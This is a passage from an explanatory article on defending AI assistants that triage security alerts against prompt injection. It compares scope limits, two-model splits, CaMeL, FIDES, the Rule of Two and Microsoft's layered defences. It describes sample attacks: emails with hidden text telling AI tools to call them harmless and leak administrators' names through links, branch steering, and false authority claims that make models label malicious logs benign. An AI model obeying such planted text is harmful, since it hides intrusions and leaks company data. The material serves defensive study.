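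The same problem affects later requests, because a model that has read planted text may ask for more records on the attacker's behalf. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outside attacker has no right to read any company records, so a SOC that followed this rule strictly would need a different model to do the searching.

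### The case for reading widely

Organisations collect logs in a SIEM because a single record seldom shows the whole attack. For example, an employee might receive an odd email. The next day, someone signs in to her account from a new device and creates a rule that hides replies. Later, an unfamiliar program starts on her laptop. Each event could have an innocent explanation, and the link between them may be the only clear sign of an intrusion. An assistant that can read only mail or only sign-ins can't find that link.

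Time limits can hide just as much. If an intruder signed in with a stolen password 40 days ago and then waited, a seven-day window won't include that sign-in. An attacker who knows the length of the window can wait until the sign-in falls outside it.

Wide access also helps clear false alarms. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* gives an example from Exaforce, which sells an AI system for SOCs. Exaforce traced suspicious activity on a customer's Amazon cloud account to the internet address of a shared employee workspace. Without the record linking the activity to the workspace, an analyst might have spent hours investigating. The article promotes Exaforce's approach, but the example is plausible.

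A more worrying risk is that a narrow scope will lead the assistant to dismiss real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI systems that could search a working SIEM on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario. The systems were more likely to dismiss alerts from real attacks when their searches returned no records. A narrow scope will produce more empty results, and an assistant that takes them as a sign that an alert is harmless will close cases it should escalate.

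The usual reply is to start with a narrow scope and widen it through fixed, recorded steps. For example, if an attacker's address signed in to other accounts, the software might add those accounts' records for the same week. This preserves the links the team already knows to look for. The SIEM's detection rules can still compare all 900,000 user-days, since the limit applies only to the model. If a rule connects an email to a sign-in, the software can include both records in the alert's scope from the start.

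The software should also distinguish "no records exist" from "records exist outside your scope", and keep an alert open while an important search is blocked. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* proposes a related safeguard, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. For some leads, the assistant needs only a count, such as learning that an address reached 40 other accounts without learning whose they were.

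This doesn't fully answer the objection, because fixed steps follow only the links that somebody thought of in advance. An assistant with wide access might notice a connection that no rule covers. This is more useful when an experienced analyst is searching for a hidden intruder than when an agent is sorting routine phishing reports. A team could reasonably allow wide read access for the search, with every outbound channel closed, and keep access narrow for routine triage. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly recommends starting agents on lower-risk uses and extending their privileges as confidence grows.

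### Has anyone measured the cost?

No published test appears to have measured how many attacks an assistant misses as it is allowed to read less data. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) comes closest, with a laboratory benchmark in which a model searches security logs to answer questions about known incidents. With both raw logs and alerts available, GPT-4o's average score was 0.248 when it could search the full history and 0.260 when it could search only the period of the incident. With alerts alone, the score rose from 0.382 to 0.459 with the same restriction.

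Narrowing the period helped slightly, probably because the model had fewer irrelevant records to search. But the researchers already knew when each incident had happened, and the questions often included the time. A SOC has to choose its window before it knows when the attack began. The benchmark also covers only incidents already found, so it can't be used to estimate how many incidents a narrow window would hide.

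The choice of records affected the score more than the choice of period. Removing the alerts and leaving only raw logs lowered the score from 0.260 to 0.213. A narrow scope should therefore include related alerts where possible, even if that makes it harder to withhold other investigations from the assistant.

Noyan tested setting permissions task by task, using 600 invented office tasks at a fictional company. Limits based on each employee's department removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by risk. Adding the task classifier raised this to 84.4%, which includes permissions the classifier removed by mistake. In a test on 100 of the tasks, it withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of them, more than double the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. These weren't SOC tasks, but the result suggests that an assistant will often need a way to request more permissions.

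Without running a model, a security team can make a first estimate of how often a proposed scope would exclude decisive evidence. It can take its closed investigations, find the record that proved each attack, and count how many of those records fall outside the scope. If 4 of 50 do, the starting scope would have missed decisive evidence in 8% of the investigations unless a later step brought it in. The estimate will be too optimistic because the team can't include attacks it never found.

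### Why narrow reading doesn't protect the verdict

Restricting what the assistant can read limits what an attacker can steal, but it does little against verdict manipulation, because the planted text is in the alert, which the assistant has to read however narrow its access is. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, false claims of authority worked even when the model saw only one log entry at a time.

A narrow scope can make a false claim harder to check. At the expenses portal, an assistant that can't see the team's test schedule can't check the claim about an approved test. Giving it the whole schedule would create a different risk, because an intruder could use the schedule to time an attack. The software could instead offer a lookup that takes an address and a time from the server's own log and returns only whether the team had approved a test.

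## Keeping attacker text away from the model that queries the data

If the model that reads an alert also searches the company's records, text planted in the alert can steer the searches. Filters stop some of these attacks, but Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular filter usually get past it. Several published designs therefore assume that some injections will succeed and keep the attacker's text away from any model that can search or act.

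### One model reads and another plans

Willison proposed the basic design in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. It uses two models, or two separate sessions of the same model. The reading model receives the hostile text and has no tools. The planning model receives the analyst's request and decides which searches to run, but never receives the hostile text. Ordinary software runs the tools and passes values between the two models.

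*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to pass a value safely. The software can show the value to the planner after strictly checking, for example, that it is a number or one of a few labels. Or it can store the value under a name such as "domain_1" and show the planner only the name. The planner can then request a search for domain_1, and the software fills in the real value when the search runs. This works much like a parameterised database query.

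Suppose three employees receive an email that poses as a payroll notice and links to a fake sign-in page. Hidden text asks AI tools to call the email harmless, look up the company's administrators and put their names in a link. One employee reports the email, and the split handles it as follows:

1. The software gives the planner the case number and the type of alert. It holds back the subject, the sender's name and the body, because the attacker wrote them.
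2. The planner requests a verdict, the domain of the main link, a count of the employees who visited it, and a check of their sign-ins.
3. The reading model receives the email and the first two questions. It returns a verdict from a fixed list (phishing, harmless or unsure) and a domain.
4. The software checks that the verdict is on the list and that the domain matches a link it found in the email itself.
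5. The software searches the web logs for the domain, finds one visitor, and searches her sign-ins.
6. The planner sees "phishing", "1 visitor" and "1 sign-in from an unknown device", and sends the case to an analyst.

The planner gets counts instead of full log rows because the rows can contain attacker text too, such as a User-Agent.

The request for the administrators' names fails. The reading model might try to follow it, but it can't search, and a list of names isn't a valid answer to either question. The attacker can still influence the answers that reach the model that queries the data.

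| What crosses | How the software checks it | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | It must be one of three labels | Get the wrong label |
| Domain | It must match a link in the email | Direct the search to a harmless link in the same email |
| Recipients | They come from the mail server's delivery record | Choose whom to email |
| Free-text summary | No reliable check exists | Pass requests and false claims to the planner |

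An attacker could register a correctly formed domain that reads like an instruction. Showing the planner "domain_1" instead of the real name avoids this problem.

### What a free-text summary lets through

If the planner requested a short summary instead, the reading model might write that the email concerns a payroll fault and that someone should check the administrators' accounts. The planner would receive this as a finding from another part of the system, and it has the tools to run the search. The attacker's request would still reach the planner, and a filter between the models might miss it because the reading model had rephrased it as ordinary technical advice.

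A summary kept away from the planner can still be unsafe for other readers. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the reading model drafts a reply that the planner sends without seeing its contents. The draft can contain hidden data or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues. In a SOC, a summary copied into a ticket could mislead a second assistant that reads tickets.

The reading model should also receive as little company data as possible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, includes a case in which planted text gets the reading model to copy private notes into a reply. The planner's program then sends the reply, so the notes leak even though the program runs exactly as written. Labels that track where each value came from stop this leak, provided an outsider can't see the contents of refused requests.

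Analysts still want summaries. In a case study on job applications, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a safer way to produce them. The planner writes a template with gaps, and software fills the gaps with values taken from each application. For an alert, the template might give the number of employees who received an email and the number who opened its link, both taken from the company's own records. The result is less flexible than a normal summary, but the attacker can't write any of its sentences. An analyst who needs more detail can open the original email as plain text.

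### Six design patterns

The two-model split is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The researchers doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do. The examples in the right-hand column apply the patterns to a SOC.

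| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | An analyst's request to isolate a laptop runs a prewritten command |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Every phishing report gets the same lookups |
| Map-reduce | A separate session reads each item and returns a restricted value, and another step combines the values | One session reads each reported email |
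| Dual LLM | A planner with tools directs a reading model without tools | The payroll email above |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and reading models | An investigation with several possible branches |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text that later steps don't need, such as the user's request | A report uses the search results but not the wording of the request |

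A fixed plan doesn't protect everything the plan handles. If the plan is to send today's calendar to a manager, planted text in the calendar can't add another recipient, but it can change the message. In a SOC, planted text could similarly change the contents of a case note.

If a model read 50 reported emails in one prompt, one email could affect the verdict on another. Map-reduce prevents this by processing each email in a separate session, but the model then can't detect that two emails belong to the same campaign. Ordinary software would have to find the connection, for example by comparing the domains.

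Most of these patterns also rely on the user's request being safe, so they wouldn't have stopped SearchLeak, in which the attacker's text arrived as the user's request. Automated triage has the same weakness if the software copies the email's subject line into the request it gives the planner.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten imagined applications but report no benchmark results. Researchers have built and tested two systems that are more complete, CaMeL and FIDES.

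### CaMeL: fixing the program first

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains how it works. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools, and uses a reading model to extract information from text. For the payroll email, a simplified program might look like this:

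    email   = get_reported_email(case)
    verdict = ask_reader(email, "Is this phishing?", labels)
    domain  = ask_reader(email, "Where does the main link lead?")
    visits  = count_visits(domain, days=7)
    if verdict != "harmless" or visits > 0:
        escalate(case)

The planner finishes the program before the email reaches either model. Text in the email can change the value of "verdict" or "domain", but it can't add a line that looks up the administrators.

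A wrong value can still do damage if it reaches a powerful tool. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and what the program may do with it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy written as a short Python function. A policy for disabling accounts could accept an account name from the mail server's delivery record and reject one from the body of an email.

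Someone has to write these policies, and *SPA* (2026) points out that the security of such systems depends on every policy being correct and complete. A SOC that connects a new ticketing tool, for example, has to decide which values may go into a ticket and who can read it.

A program can also leak information through its choice of actions. Suppose it opens the link in a reported email only if the recipient is an administrator. The web request contains no company data, but the attacker learns from the visit to their server that the recipient is an administrator. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values used to choose between branches. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes this mode as designed to prevent this leak, but does not analyse it.

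### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The FIDES planner chooses one step at a time, so it can react to some results, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The first is trusted or untrusted, and anything built from both kinds of data is untrusted. The second lists the people who may read the data. If the planner combines two records, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, the phishing email and the sign-in records might have these lists:

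{sender, employee, analyst} ∩ {analyst, administrator} = {analyst}.

The analyst can see an answer based on both sources. FIDES would block any message giving the sender that answer, even if planted text had caused the model to write it, because it compares the lists and does not analyse the wording.

FIDES uses two main rules. An action with serious effects, such as disabling an account, has to come from trusted data. Data may leave only if every recipient is on its list of readers. An organisation can apply either rule or both to a tool, and set different requirements for different parts of a tool call. For example, it might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body.

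A simple version of this system would be nearly useless for triage, because once the planner had read one email, the whole conversation would become untrusted and the software would block every serious action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables that the planner can pass on without reading. The planner can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's labels.

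When the planner needs only one fact from an email, a reading model can answer in a restricted form. FIDES can label the answer by how much information it can carry. A yes or no carries the least, a choice from a list carries more, and free text carries the most. An organisation can then write a rule that lets the planner act on a yes or no, even from an untrusted email, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction.

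### Test results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications, with injections planted in the data. Using GPT-4o, an ordinary agent followed 152 injections. FIDES followed none with its rules on and 21 with them off. A competing defence, in which the model chooses its tools at the start and loses access to the rest, allowed 20.

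The researchers corrected these counts by hand and excluded, among other cases, attacks that changed text without altering the agent's actions or leaking data. Verdict manipulation can take this form, so a score of zero doesn't mean every summary was accurate.

The ordinary agent also followed no injections once the researchers enforced the same rules on it, but FIDES can complete more tasks under those rules. The table shows the share of tasks each GPT-4o agent completed when there was no attack.

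| Application | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES's completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same rules, but 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o using the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old now, so a current one might lose less. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are designed to prevent.

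Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, put the loss on AgentDojo for systems such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because companies rarely let an unprotected agent take serious actions without asking a person. They therefore measured the share of tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. Using o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%.

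PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES but shows the planner the rules and labels, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over the benchmark (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

PRUDENTIA can also reduce the number of approvals by asking the user to endorse a whole text as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This makes sense for a colleague's to-do list, but a SOC should switch it off for reported emails, because an analyst who endorsed a malicious one by mistake would give the attacker's instructions the same status as her own.

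In a second test, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, which it could do without reading the post, whereas a triage assistant has to get some information out of the hostile text.

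Another follow-up suggests that CaMeL works less well when an agent can't plan far ahead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark called OSWorld. Its programs needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Routine phishing triage probably needs short programs like those on AgentDojo, since most reports need the same few lookups. A search for a hidden intruder is harder to plan because each step depends on what the last one found.

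Researchers are also adapting these systems for agents that run longer or work together. *SPA* covers agents that keep information between requests, as the Phishing Triage Agent keeps its lessons. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, in which agents exchange trusted instructions and outside data through separate channels. This separation could protect a second assistant that reads the first one's tickets.

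None of these tests used security alerts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also notes that the FIDES evaluation did not use the exception for short answers. The zero in the attack results therefore doesn't cover a design where the planner acts on a verdict from the reading model.

### The Rule of Two

Many organisations can't rebuild an assistant around labels and variables, especially one they bought. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

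- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. Meta's third property also includes changes, such as deleting a file.

An alert summariser has to read hostile text, so it always has property A. Without review, it can have access to sensitive records or an outbound channel, but not both. An assistant that reads sign-in records and only displays a summary passes the test if its display can't send data out. A tool that opens suspicious links also passes if it holds no company data.

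On a strict reading of Meta's rule, the Phishing Triage Agent has all three properties, because it reads reported emails, has access to security data and can resolve alerts. The rule is mainly about the most serious consequences, but an alert closed by mistake can hide a break-in, so the agent's closures are still worth checking.

Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session. A phishing tool could open the email's links while it has no company data, then permanently lose its internet access before it reads the sign-in records. Ordinary software has to enforce the change, because planted text could cause a model to reverse it. Per-alert permissions are still useful afterwards, since they limit what the tool can read.

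### Closing the outbound channels

Under the Rule of Two, a summariser that needs both hostile text and sensitive records should have no outbound channels. Its display should contain no live links that the model wrote. Google's fix for Gemini Cloud Assist turned such links into plain text, but removing any URLs the model writes and having the software build links to internal records from their case numbers is safer. The same restriction has to apply to tickets and chat messages that contain the summary.

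The display also shouldn't load any image whose address came from the model. The software has to remove such images before any of the answer appears, and it shouldn't rely on a list of trusted sites. SearchLeak got past both a safeguard that acted too late and a list of this kind. Alert summaries seldom need pictures, and the application can supply its own icons.

Open web access is harder to remove, because a phishing investigation often has to find out where a link leads. Meta suggests letting an agent open only addresses that a trusted source returned, not ones it built itself. A phishing link doesn't come from a trusted source, so a separate program with no company data should open it exactly as it appears in the email. The program can return a fixed set of facts, such as whether the page asks for a password. The attacker can still see that somebody opened the link, so the decision to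 open it shouldn't depend on anything secret.

The summariser shouldn't have tools that send email, create files or run code. If it must send a message, the software should allow only preset recipients. Microsoft's June 2026 guidance also recommends data-loss checks on the contents of tool calls. These can catch a card number or a labelled document, but may miss a list of administrators' names, which looks like ordinary text. Approving a destination doesn't make every message to it safe. In the guidance's invoice scenario, the stolen data went to a server that the company had approved.

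### Microsoft's layered defences

Microsoft combines filters with fixed restrictions. It calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to work, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but says that nobody yet knows how to detect every indirect prompt injection deterministically.

Microsoft's probabilistic layers include carefully written standing instructions and two defences from LLMail-Inject, Prompt Shields and Spotlighting. Spotlighting can put random markers around outside text, insert a special character between all its words, or encode all of it. The last two methods mark the text throughout, so a forged ending should be less convincing. Microsoft warns that each method can affect how well the model does its task.

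The deterministic layers include access controls and blocks on known ways of sending data out, such as images and some links. Microsoft relies on the user's consent for the risks that remain. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

These layers complement the two-model split. A filter in front of the reading model may prevent some wrong verdicts, which the split can't do. The split limits the damage when the filter misses something, as several filters did with instructions in LogJack's log entries. Microsoft lists the design patterns and FIDES as research that will support its next defences, so Security Copilot may not use them yet.

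### When the reading model returns the wrong verdict

All of these designs still expose the reading model to the attacker's text. FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer as low-risk because it is too short to carry an instruction, but in phishing triage the attacker may only need to control that answer. If an answer of "harmless" closes the alert, the attack succeeds without breaking any of the system's rules.

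Foerster and colleagues call a similar attack Branch Steering. In their tests, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The planner had already written a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. A phishing email can likewise steer the triage program into its existing branch for closing the alert. Restricting the answer to a few labels doesn't solve this, since false claims of authority still got Pandey and Bhujang's model to call 33% of malicious logs benign when its output was restricted this way.

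A sensible rule is to let the reading model make an alert more urgent on its own, but to have the software close an alert only if there is also evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the email. The software could check whether the linked page asks for a password, whether the mail server authenticated the sender, and whether anyone who opened the link had an unusual sign-in afterwards.

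Suppose that planted text produces a wrong "harmless" verdict 33% of the time, and that the other checks miss 20% of phishing emails. If the two failures are independent, the attacker gets the alert closed in

0.33 × 0.20 = 0.066, or 6.6% of cases.

The failures won't always be independent. An email sent from a supplier's hacked account will pass the sender check, and if it links to a new phishing page on a reputable site, it may pass the others too. Asking a second model to read the same email adds less protection than it seems to, because the same false story could mislead both. Foerster and colleagues designed one of their image attacks to get past a second model that checked the first one's answer.

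Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model name the fields that support any benign verdict, so that software can look up who wrote them. If the verdict relies on the sender's claim in the email that the message is a security test, the software should ignore the verdict and keep the alert open. The company's own record of approved tests would support that claim. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend treating the model's output only as advice when an alert is serious.

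If the evidence is missing or conflicts with the verdict, an analyst should decide. She needs to see the original fields and who wrote each one, preferably before the model's answer. Kolluri and colleagues similarly suggest that approval screens show where data came from and whether it is trusted.

The team can also have analysts recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If the assistant closes 200 alerts a day and analysts recheck 20, they have only a 10% chance of catching any particular mistake. Over several weeks, though, the rechecks would show how often the assistant closes alerts it should have escalated.
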